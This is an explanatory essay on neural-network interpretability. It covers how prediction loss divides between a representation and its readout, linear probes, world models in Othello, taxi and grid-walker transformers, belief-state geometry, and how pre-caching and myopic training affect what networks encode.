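Some of the parts are hard to measure. The floor is known for artificial data such as random Othello games, but not for ordinary text. It is also hard to tell whether information is missing from the representation or present but inaccessible to the reader, because any actual reader's loss gives only an upper bound on H(Y | R).

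Santoso and colleagues ran into this difficulty in an experiment with corrupted text. The corruption was reversible, and they supplied the length of the original text, so the floor was zero. They trained one encoder to predict the original characters and another to produce matching representations for different versions of the same text. They then used each encoder's output to look up the original among 40,000 candidates. They found it 99.985% of the time with the first encoder and 0.52% of the time with the second. The second encoder could have discarded the text or only made it hard to read, and the experiment did not establish which.

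### An example with two bits

Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. We measure loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms, so assigning probability one half to each value of Y gives a loss of exactly 1 bit (about 0.69 nats). The lowest possible loss is zero, because a and b determine Y.

Suppose first that the representation is the pair (a, b) and V contains only linear readers. Such a reader computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability that Y is 1. The score should be high for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and low for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But for any choice of weights:

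s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

The average score is therefore the same whether Y is 1 or 0. Lowering the loss on some inputs raises it by at least as much on the others, because the logarithmic penalty rises more when a confident prediction is wrong than it falls when one is right. The best linear reader always gives a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit.

Adding a third coordinate, equal to a XOR b, to the representation lets a linear readout give that coordinate a large weight and ignore the other two. If the score is 5 when the coordinate is 1 and −5 when it is 0, the loss is about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A readout that gives the third coordinate no weight still has a loss of at least 1 bit.

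| Representation | Linear readout | Lost | Out of reach | Shortfall | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a only | Best possible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (a, b) | Best possible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a, b, a XOR b) | Ignores the third coordinate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (a, b, a XOR b) | Best possible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these networks have the same loss for three different reasons. In the third row, a probe would find the answer to the whole task in the representation with perfect accuracy, but that information doesn't affect the network's predictions because the readout doesn't use it.

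The example also shows why an improvement sometimes can't be credited to the representation or the readout alone. The loss stays at 1 bit if we only add the coordinate or only retrain the readout, and doing both removes the bit. Adding the coordinate alone does move the bit from "out of reach" to "shortfall" in the split, but this change isn't visible in the loss.

### Where to cut the network

An earlier layer has to compute the third coordinate. A network with one hidden layer can do this with two neurons, since for bits a and b:

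a XOR b = max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

If the network is cut after the two neurons, a linear readout can get the answer from the representation. If it is cut before them, the representation is just (a, b), and the readout computes XOR itself, which a network with one hidden layer can do exactly. The network and its loss are the same either way, but the position of the cut determines whether computing XOR counts as part of the representation or the readout.

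Improving a representation therefore means doing some of the computation earlier. If Othello-GPT is cut at the input, the readout has to compute the board state. If it is cut in the middle, the layers before the cut compute the board state, and if it is cut just before the final linear map, the readout has little left to compute. Whether the representation lowers the loss separately from the algorithm is well defined only for a particular cut and a particular class of readers.

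Moving the boundary between the representation and the computation that reads it can greatly change a linear probe's loss. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) examines transformers with two streams of activations, one for the state of the text so far and one for the prediction. Linear probes for the next token had a loss of 4.8 to 5.4 nats at the top of the state stream, close to the 5.24 nats of a bigram model, which predicts from the latest token alone. In the prediction stream, their loss was 3.5 to 3.7 nats.

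The ranking of the streams also depends on what the probe predicts. Probes for the previous token did well throughout the state stream, with a loss of 2.03 nats at the top layer of one model. In that model's prediction stream, their loss rose from 3.44 nats at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while the activations became better for predicting the next token.

A cut must also specify which token positions the reader receives. In an example from Santoso and colleagues, the task is to output two fair bits in order, but the representation holds them in the opposite order. A reader that receives only the first position when predicting the first bit, and only the second when predicting the second, does no better than chance, but one that receives both positions can swap the bits and make no errors. A probe that receives only one position may therefore underestimate what a transformer's readout can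 use.

### Which readers to allow

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) recommend giving the probe the same architecture as the component that receives the representation. They applied this to attention heads and syntax trees, which show how the words in a sentence depend on one another. They estimated that an English sentence contains, on average, 31.2 bits of information about its tree. A probe built like an attention head could extract up to 28.0 of these bits from BERT, leaving 3.2 that it could not extract. A more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier work, extracted only 23 bits, so relying on it would understate what an attention head could use by about 5 bits.

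These figures describe what an attention head could extract if someone trained it to. When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights of BERT's actual heads, none produced anything close to a syntax tree. The shortfall therefore appears large for any single head, although several heads may each use part of the tree. BERT's training never required its heads to output trees, so this shortfall need not harm its predictions.

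At the last layer of a language model, the right class of functions is linear maps followed by softmax, because the model's own readout has that form. For a cut in the middle, the corresponding class contains every function the remaining layers could compute with any setting of their weights. Finding the best setting would mean retraining those layers, which takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually train linear probes instead. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trains these probes at each layer to predict the next token and defines a "Readout Accessibility Gap" between what the probe and the model's readout recover. It treats the probe's result as a lower bound on the information in the representation.

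A linear probe can miss information even when the network encodes every feature along its own direction. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider a layer that encodes many possible features, of which at most k are active at once. The number of dimensions the layer needs grows roughly in proportion to k if the readout can use any method to recover the features, and nearly in proportion to k² if the readout must be linear. In a layer of intermediate size, a nonlinear readout may therefore recover some information that a linear probe cannot. However, the result concerns recovering every feature accurately, and a good prediction may need only a few of them.

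Limits on the size of a reader's weights also affect its prediction loss. Santoso and colleagues analyse a representation with two directions and a linear reader that pays a fixed penalty for large weights. Rescaling the directions loses no information, and a linear reader without the penalty would do equally well before and after. With the penalty, one rescaling raised the reader's squared error from 0.13 to 0.21 when the target depended on the first direction, but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.31 when the target depended on the second.

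### Is the question empty?

If the answer depends on where a researcher divides the network, one could argue that there is nothing to find out. On this view, a network performs one long computation, and its predictions are the same whichever part is said to produce a representation.

This is a good objection to any claim that the representation is responsible for some share of the loss without a stated cut and class of readers. Once both are fixed, however, the comparison is about the network and has a definite answer. Suppose the cut in Othello-GPT comes after layer 4, and V contains every setting of the weights in layers 5 to 7 and the final linear map. The contribution of the early layers is then:

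H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | R)

The contribution of the middle-layer activations is how much better the best version of the last three layers could predict from them than from the original token vectors. The residual stream has the same shape at every layer, so the same kind of reader can take either as input. In the XOR example, with linear readers, the third coordinate contributes 1 bit.

This difference tells us more about a well-trained network than the sizes of the four parts do. The loss of Chawla and colleagues' network for ordinary Othello is only about 0.01 nats above the floor. As long as V includes the actual readout, the information lost, the information out of reach and the shortfall can't add up to more than that gap at any cut. All three are tiny because both sides of the cut work almost perfectly, so their sizes don't show how much each side contributed.

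Researchers can also change either the representation or the computation that reads it while holding the other fixed. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Pythia-1B, a language model with public copies from many stages of training. The researchers kept the hidden states from an early copy and replaced only the readout, here the matrix that converts the last hidden state into a score for each token. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model at step 1,000 of training scored "is" above "are". With the readout from the end of training, the same hidden state gave "are" the higher score.

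Early in training, linear probes could already decode from the hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own readout did not yet favour the matching verb. Replacing that readout with another from the same class of linear maps leaves the representation unchanged. If the replacement lowers the average loss, the original readout's loss must have been above the lowest achievable within that class by at least the size of the improvement.

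He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout started using the information in the hidden states sooner, but the final loss was almost the same. This is weaker evidence of independence than the swap, because the hidden states and the readout adapt to each other during training. The researchers also trained each model only once.

Their formula for the change in a token's score shows why the two contributions don't always add up. If h is the hidden state, w is the token's row in the readout matrix and Δ marks the change between two stages of training, then:

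change in score = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the new hidden state with the old readout, and the second from the old hidden state with the new readout. The third exists only when both have changed, as with the bit in the XOR example. Swaps can measure the first two terms separately, but assigning the third to either the hidden state or the readout would be arbitrary.

### A similar split for image encoders

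Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, divided the errors of 169 image encoders in a similar way. These networks learn to represent images without labels, and researchers then train a linear probe on the representations to classify the images. The encoder and the readout are therefore separate from the start, so there is an obvious place to cut. The four parts are:

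- approximation error, which even the best encoder and probe of the chosen architectures would make
- representation usability error, which comes from using the pretrained encoder instead of the best possible one
- probe generalization error, which comes from training the probe on a limited number of labelled images
- encoder generalization error, which comes from pretraining the encoder on a limited number of images

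Usability error covers both information the encoder discarded and information a linear probe cannot extract. Probe generalization error is one source of the shortfall in the earlier split. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) divides the error of linear probes on language models more simply, into error inherited from pretraining and error from having few labelled examples.

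Dubois and colleagues estimated each source of error by changing which images they used to train and test the probe, without pretraining the encoders again. Usability error was once the largest, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019. Probe generalization error then became the largest, while approximation error was negligible. Most of the early progress therefore came from making representations easier for a linear probe to use.

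The division depends on the order in which the limitations enter the calculation. Dubois and colleagues found that reversing the order of the two generalization errors made little difference to their results. Another order would measure the probe's generalization error with the best possible encoder instead of the pretrained one. They rejected it because it would hide how much a representation helps a probe learn from few examples.

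That effect can reverse the ranking of two encoders. When a linear probe was trained on all the labels, the SwAV encoder reached 76% accuracy and the MSN encoder reached 74%. With only three labelled images per category, SwAV fell to 37% and MSN to 63%. SwAV's representations allowed a more accurate linear probe, but finding that probe took many more examples.

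## Accurate prediction without a complete world representation

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that perfect prediction implies the right state structure in a model's outputs, but that nearly perfect prediction may not. Some Othello networks come within about a hundredth of a nat of the lowest possible loss, but this alone does not establish that they represent the world behind their data faithfully.

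### Exact and nearly exact prediction

Vafa and colleagues consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. In each state some tokens are legal, and each legal token leads to one next state. A model recovers such a world if it can generate every legal sequence and no illegal one. They prove that this is equivalent to exact next-token prediction, which means that after every legal sequence, the model gives positive probability to every legal next token and none to any illegal one. A sequence is legal if each token is legal after the tokens before it, so a model that is right about every next token is also right about every sequence.

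The theorem concerns only the model's outputs, so a complete lookup table for tic-tac-toe would satisfy it without containing a world representation.

A variant of the game Connect Four shows what can happen when prediction is only nearly exact. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows. They play until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. The state is the number of discs in each column. Now take a model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. A column can hold anything from 0 to n discs, and it has room in n of those n + 1 cases. The share of states in which every column has room is therefore:

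(n / (n + 1))⁷

This is 34% with the usual six rows but 99.3% with 1,000 rows, where the model outputs a valid column in more than 99% of states although it encodes nothing about the board.

This figure weights every state equally, but full columns are more common late in a game. If both players choose at random among the open columns, no column fills until roughly 96% of the moves have been played. Until then the model's probabilities are exactly right, and its average loss over a whole game is only about 0.02 nats above the minimum possible.

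The example is extreme because the board rarely affects which moves are legal. In Othello the legal moves change every turn, so a model that ignored the board would have a much higher loss. Representing the state can lower the loss only to the extent that the state changes the next token's probabilities.

### Longer continuations and the taxi experiment

Two states can allow the same next moves but different moves later. Vafa and colleagues give a pair of Connect Four boards for which the shortest continuation that is legal on one board but not the other has four moves. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal on both boards. Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that use longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences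 that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the right continuations after one but not the other. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a small threshold.

In 2024 they applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and one from random walks. Here, precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the model finds.

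| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Intersection found by linear probe | Compression (precision) | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time but coped poorly with detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 50%, none were valid, while the random-walk model still completed 97% of its routes. The researchers also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes. It contained physically impossible streets and was much less accurate than a map drawn from true routes with the same rate of random errors. They concluded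 that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

Their tests gave a more favourable result for Othello. The network trained on random legal games did well on both tests and played near-perfect games despite detours, but the one trained on championship games did poorly on both and failed as soon as detours began.

Later work has changed the interpretation of the taxi results. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the same task from adding layers and almost none from widening them. More importantly, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and found an accurate map. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations to represent the taxi as next to its destination. For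 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move completed the journey in at least one trial. In another test, they injected the activation direction for one intersection and supplied a legal move. For 76.6% of streets, the correct neighbour's direction then grew more than any other intersection's.

Most of the model's errors came from losing track of the current intersection on this map. The directions that represent different intersections overlap, because the model packs about 4,500 of them mostly into 244 dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model then predicts a turn that is legal only there. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of these errors. The signal was weakest late in long journeys. In the 2024 map test, starts and destinations were a median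 of 32 moves apart, while those in training were about 9 moves apart.

Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes encoded the correct shared intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the test. For this model, a low compression score reflects errors during difficult continuations rather than a failure to represent two routes as ending in the same place. This explanation may not apply to the models trained on shortest routes, which also did badly at distinguishing different states.

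### Grouping states by their legal moves

Another way to test for a world model is to examine how a network generalises when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version an inductive bias probe. For Othello, they give every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a small sample of labelled games, and examine its predictions for other games. They repeat this with many sets of labels. A network that generalises by board should give two games the same label if they reach the same board, and often different labels if they reach different boards.

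Training on Othello did not produce this pattern in their transformer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different boards, while an untrained network scored 0.71 and 0.84. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the transformer was grouping boards with the same legal moves. In all five network architectures they tested, predictions for different boards were more alike when the boards allowed the same moves. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often produced a wrong board that still implied the correct set of legal moves.

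The same researchers found a similar gap in physics. A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

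These results are evidence about what a network learns easily from a few examples. They do not show that the board is absent from its activations, since fine-tuning can produce a rule based on legal moves even if the full board is available. Information about legal moves and about the full state can coexist, as in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions in the activations but probes can still tell them apart. Beckmann and colleagues point out that this arrangement makes small errors less harmful, because a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is often legal at the true one.

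### Equal loss with different representations

Comparing networks with the same loss tests more directly whether loss determines the representation. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) makes this comparison on a task simple enough that the best possible predictions can be calculated. A walker starts at the centre of a grid, takes 20 steps, and must end at a fixed point. All paths that satisfy these conditions are equally likely. The network receives the first few steps and predicts the next one.

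Suppose that the walker must return to its starting point. Let (x, y) be its position and τ the number of steps remaining, and define u = x + y and v = x − y. Every step changes both u and v by 1, up or down. If Δu and Δv are those changes, the probability of the step is:

P(step) = ¼ × (1 − Δu × u/τ) × (1 − Δv × v/τ)

For a walker two squares to the right of the start with 14 steps left, this gives probabilities of 16/49 for left, 9/49 for right, and 12/49 each for up and down. At the starting point, each direction has a probability of 1/4 no matter how many steps remain. Position and remaining time are therefore always enough to make the best prediction of the next step, but sometimes less information is enough. In another version, obstacles leave the walker with the same choice between up and down at three different positions, even though its later options differ.

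The researchers trained 36 small transformers and 60 recurrent networks on three versions of the task. A recurrent network processes one step at a time and carries a single hidden state forward. Every transformer came within 0.014% of the lowest possible loss. The recurrent networks with 256 hidden units did equally well, and the worst of the smaller ones had a loss 0.25% above the minimum.

In the transformers, the first attention layer averages over all the steps so far with nearly equal weights. Each step contributes a vector, with left opposite to right and up opposite to down, so the average gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps taken. After right, right and up, for example, it is (2/3, 1/3). Another part of the average encodes the number of steps, roughly as its logarithm. The result is close to three numbers:

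(x/t, y/t, log t)

Here t is the number of steps taken. Since every walk has 20 steps, these numbers determine both the position and the time remaining. Later layers convert them into probabilities for the next step. The researchers found nearly the same three-number representation in well-trained transformers for all three versions of the task. The activations after the MLP differed much more between versions.

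Linear probes also recovered the three numbers from the recurrent networks. When the researchers instead predicted the activations from the numbers, the numbers explained 86% to 99% of the variance in the transformers' activations after the first attention layer, but only 48% to 79% in the recurrent networks' hidden states. The recurrent networks encode the walker's position and time mixed with other information and have no separate stage for representing them.

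Networks with equal loss can therefore differ in how they organise what they represent, and at which stage, but this does not show that a network can do without the state. A recurrent network has to keep track of the walker's position because its hidden state is its only record of the past. A transformer can look back at earlier steps, so it has less need to keep details that the next prediction does not use. The study suggests that it keeps them because attention computes them with so little computation, though pre-caching (computation for the benefit of later positions) could also play a part in such cases. The study did not test whether the two kinds of network would do equally well on unfamiliar walks, and equal loss does not imply that they would.

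### Changing the geometry without changing the function

Networks that give the same output for every input can still have very different activations. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies this in networks with one hidden layer. It shows that the changes it considers that preserve a network's outputs reduce to three operations on hidden neurons: rescaling them, duplicating them and adding new ones.

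The XOR network described earlier illustrates two of these. For bits a and b, its neurons are h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. If we multiply the input weights and bias of h₂ by 100 and change its output weight from −2 to −0.02, the output stays the same for every input. But the distance between the activations for (1, 1) and (0, 1) rises from about 1.4 to about 100, while the distance between those for (0, 0) and (0, 1) remains 1.

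If we add a third neuron, h₃ = max(0, 100a), with an output weight of zero, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which previously produced identical activations, produce activations 100 units apart. The network has gained a representation of a, but its loss is unchanged because h₃ doesn't affect the output.

With enough extra neurons, this freedom becomes very large. Theiss and colleagues measure the correlation between the pattern of similarities among a network's activations and an arbitrary reference pattern. For neurons like those above, and test inputs that satisfy a mild independence condition, they prove that this correlation can come as close as desired to 1 or −1 without changing the function the network computes. For ten test inputs, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough.

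Trained networks may vary less than the theorem allows. If we choose the version of the network with the smallest total squared weights, unused neurons like h₃ disappear, and under some further conditions only one geometry remains. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, favours such solutions. The theorem still limits what anyone can infer from the function alone.

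Suppose that two models that predict tokens or labels always give identical probabilities. If their final activations and output weights vary in every available direction, which rules out neurons that the output ignores, then a linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this can fail when the probabilities are only almost identical. They construct models whose predictions become arbitrarily close while their final activations remain far from any linear match. The work on state structure shows the same contrast between exact and nearly exact prediction. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantially different representations in image classifiers with similar performance.

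Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained transformers to name a node that follows a given node in a graph. Accuracy was above 99.9% for every type of graph. They then compared distances between the activations for different nodes with distances in the graph. The rank correlation was about 0.04 for 60 nodes in a chain or a ring, and 0.63 for a less regular network with some long-range links. The models have the current state, because the input token names the current node, but they can memorise what follows each node without arranging the nodes as a map.

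### When networks must recover hidden variables

Under some conditions, training favours recovering the variables that generated the data. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, assume that hidden bits determine each observation and that the observation determines the bits. They write each bit as +1 or −1 and measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of different bits multiplied together in any term. The XOR of two bits is then their product, up to sign, so it has degree 2. The complexity of a solution with several stages is the sum of the stages' degrees.

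For a single task, a direct solution provably never needs more computation than one that first computes a representation. With many tasks, a shared representation can reduce the total computation, because the network computes it once and each task then needs only a simpler function. Even then, the representation may not contain the original bits. If the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, every representation that keeps the necessary information requires the same average amount of computation in the limit.

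The result changes when simpler functions of the hidden bits are more likely to be chosen as tasks. In that case, as the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution recovers the original bits, except that their order and signs may differ. Zhang and colleagues regard next-token prediction as a large collection of tasks, so this may help explain why language models often encode recognisable facts.

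The theorem is not evidence that low loss alone requires a world representation, because all the competing solutions fit the training data perfectly. The proof that the network recovers the world representation assumes that it learns the simplest of these solutions. It also requires some tasks whose answer is just one of the hidden bits. Zhang and colleagues show that an unsuitable architecture can lead to a different representation.

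Their strongest argument for recovering the hidden variables concerns data unlike the training set. In one theorem, the training data include only cases where few of the hidden bits are −1, while the test data include every combination. The target is +1 or −1 and depends on the product of many hidden bits. If the right representation simplifies the task enough, a network that has recovered the bits fits the training data perfectly and makes no test errors. The simplest direct solution also fits the training data perfectly, but its mean squared error on the test data is above 1, which is worse than always answering zero.

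Average loss can hide such a difference because unusual cases contribute little to it. In the taxi data, only 0.1% of training states were at least 60 moves into a route and at least 20 moves from the goal. If a model's loss in those states were one nat higher than necessary, its average loss would rise by only 0.001 nats. Such states made up 5.4% of the 2026 test on long routes, where the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of journeys. But the taxi model failed in these conditions despite having an accurate map, so poor performance on unfamiliar data does not by itself show that a network lacks a world representation.

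## Why networks represent facts the next prediction does not need

Probes on Othello networks recover even discs that don't affect which moves are legal, and the taxi model distinguishes intersections that allow the same turns. Encoding such distinctions cannot lower the loss on the next token, but it may lower the loss on later tokens, as a small artificial process illustrates.

### Belief states in a three-state process

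A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states and emits a token with each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses an example called Zero-One-Random, which cycles through three hidden states in the order S₀, S₁, Sᵣ. S₀ always emits 0, S₁ always emits 1, and Sᵣ emits 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Someone who knows these rules but starts watching at an unknown moment can only give each state a probability. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state. Let the row vector η hold them, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting token x. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief state after x:

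η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. Suppose the first token is 1. S₀ cannot have emitted it. S₁ always emits a 1 and then moves to Sᵣ, so this path has probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Sᵣ emits a 1 half the time and then moves to S₀, so this path has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their sum, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 that the process is now in Sᵣ and 1/3 that it is in S₀.

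If the second token is also 1, only Sᵣ can have emitted it, so the process is now in S₀ and the observer knows its state from then on. If the second token is 0, S₀ and Sᵣ are equally likely to have emitted it (1/3 × 1 and 2/3 × 1/2), so the observer considers the process equally likely to be in S₁ or S₀ now.

Three of the possible belief states give the same probabilities for the next token:

| Tokens so far | Belief in S₀, S₁, Sᵣ | Probability that the next token is 1 | If the next token is 0, the one after it is |
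|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 with probability 2/3 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | certainly 0 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | certainly 1 |

A predictor that kept only its current next-token probabilities could not distinguish 01 from 10. After one more 0, it would have to give 0 and 1 equal probability, and its loss would be ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), compared with zero for a predictor that had kept the belief state.

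This argument applies directly to recurrent networks, but a transformer can recompute the belief state at each position from the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. They hypothesize that a transformer with the lowest possible loss holds the belief state somewhere across its layers at each position, though not necessarily in the last one. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, define a belief state as any vector from which one could generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. They prove that a perfect next-token predictor can have last-layer activations that are not a belief state.

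### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues tested their hypothesis on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. Each state favours one token but can emit any of them, so an observer never becomes certain of the state. A belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each token moves the point according to its own rule, and applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

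The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences and calculated the correct belief state for every input. They then used linear regression to find the best map of this form from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream:

belief state ≈ W × activations + c

The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When the team fitted the map to 20% of the data, the fractal also appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture or the random starting weights. The probe results in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* may have come from those.

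Mess3 cannot show that a network keeps distinctions the next token doesn't need, however. By the process's transition probabilities, the chance that the next token is A is:

P(A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in the state that favours A)

The same holds for B and C, so the next-token probabilities determine the belief state completely. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must have this information in its last layer. The experiment also shows that the layer encodes it almost linearly.

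The evidence that networks represent distinctions the next prediction does not need comes from a second process, RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, but the third depends on both. The process has 36 belief states, and many of them share the same next-token probabilities. In the transformer trained on RRXOR, linear regression could not recover the belief states from any single layer, but it could from the combined activations of all the layers. Distances between the encoded belief states closely matched the distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31).

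The absence from the last layer fits the theory, since just before its output a network can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token. An earlier blog post about the work, also called *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, covered only Mess3, and its author later regretted leaving out RRXOR because it was the more direct test.

For both processes, versions of the network with lower loss encoded the belief states more accurately. This is a correlation over training, while the rest of the network was improving too. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly but does not encode the belief states linearly, so a network can reach the lowest possible loss without the linear representation they found.

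The original experiment showed that the network encodes belief states but, as the researchers acknowledge, did not test whether the network computes them through Bayesian updates. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later examined that question for the attention mechanism. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that the original experiment also did not use interventions to test the directions it recovered. It therefore leaves open whether the network can use the belief states it encodes.

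### Three routes for the training signal

The theory of belief states describes what an ideal predictor would keep track of. It does not explain how training on next-token loss gets a transformer to do so. Rofin and colleagues approach this through the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight and so determines each training step. They choose one layer and one token position and split the gradient into three parts:

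- The direct part comes from the loss on the very next token and passes through the activations at the chosen point.
- The pre-cached part comes from the losses on later tokens. It also passes through those activations, because attention heads at later positions read them.
- The shared part includes everything that bypasses those activations. It can still change them, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

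The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient. Because of the shared part, a network that learns to compute a fact at positions where it is useful tends to compute it at other positions too. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

To measure how much each part of the training update contributes to encoding a fact, researchers train a network twice. After the first run, they fit a linear probe for the fact, then repeat the run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At every step, they calculate how far each part of the update moves the activations along the probe's direction towards their final values. They add up these movements over the run to get that part's influence.

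The Othello network had six layers and trained on about five million random games. A disc counted as relevant to the next move if flipping it would change the set of legal moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part on the encoding of discs on the 16 central squares.

| Part of the gradient | Relevant discs | Irrelevant discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
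| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant discs, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the other two influences are positive. This would explain why probes recover these discs, but less accurately than relevant ones. The difference in accuracy grows with depth, as expected if the last layers are mostly used for the next prediction.

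For irrelevant discs, the midpoint of the interval is about 6.4 for the shared influence and 1.8 for the pre-cached influence. If those estimates are roughly right, the network encodes irrelevant discs mostly as a by-product of weights it needs for relevant ones. Such a by-product need not lower the loss on any token, now or later. However, the estimates come from a single training run, and Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual squares as quite noisy.

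### What myopic training removes

If pre-caching helps, preventing it should raise the loss. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced myopic training to prevent it. Later positions can still use the activations at earlier ones, but the gradient from their losses no longer reaches those activations. Training therefore never rewards a position for computing something that only later positions need.

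Rofin and colleagues applied this method to small language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Ordinary training gave a loss of 2.53 nats and myopic training gave 3.29. This difference of 0.76 nats is large. Myopic training more than halved the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token, from about 8% to under 4%.

The 0.76 nats does not clearly measure the value of representing facts ahead of time, because the representations that the researchers probed hardly differed between the myopic and ordinary models. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well on both, so the models encoded simple syntax equally well and still had very different losses. The exception among the tested features was how far into the story a token came, which the ordinary models learned partly through pre-caching. The probes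 did not test for most of what the myopic models lacked.

Myopic training also prevents some circuits from forming, as one of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks shows. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens. The next ten come from whichever tokens most often followed the token A in the first half. A network can solve this with two layers of attention. The first marks each position where the previous token was A, and the second finds the most common token among the marked positions. The marks don't help predict the random tokens in the first half, so myopic training doesn't teach the first layer to produce them, and the second layer lacks the marks it needs. Myopic networks predicted the first token of the second half correctly 76% of the time, compared with 99% for ordinary ones. On a simpler version that needs only one layer of attention, myopic training with the usual shared weights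 did no harm.

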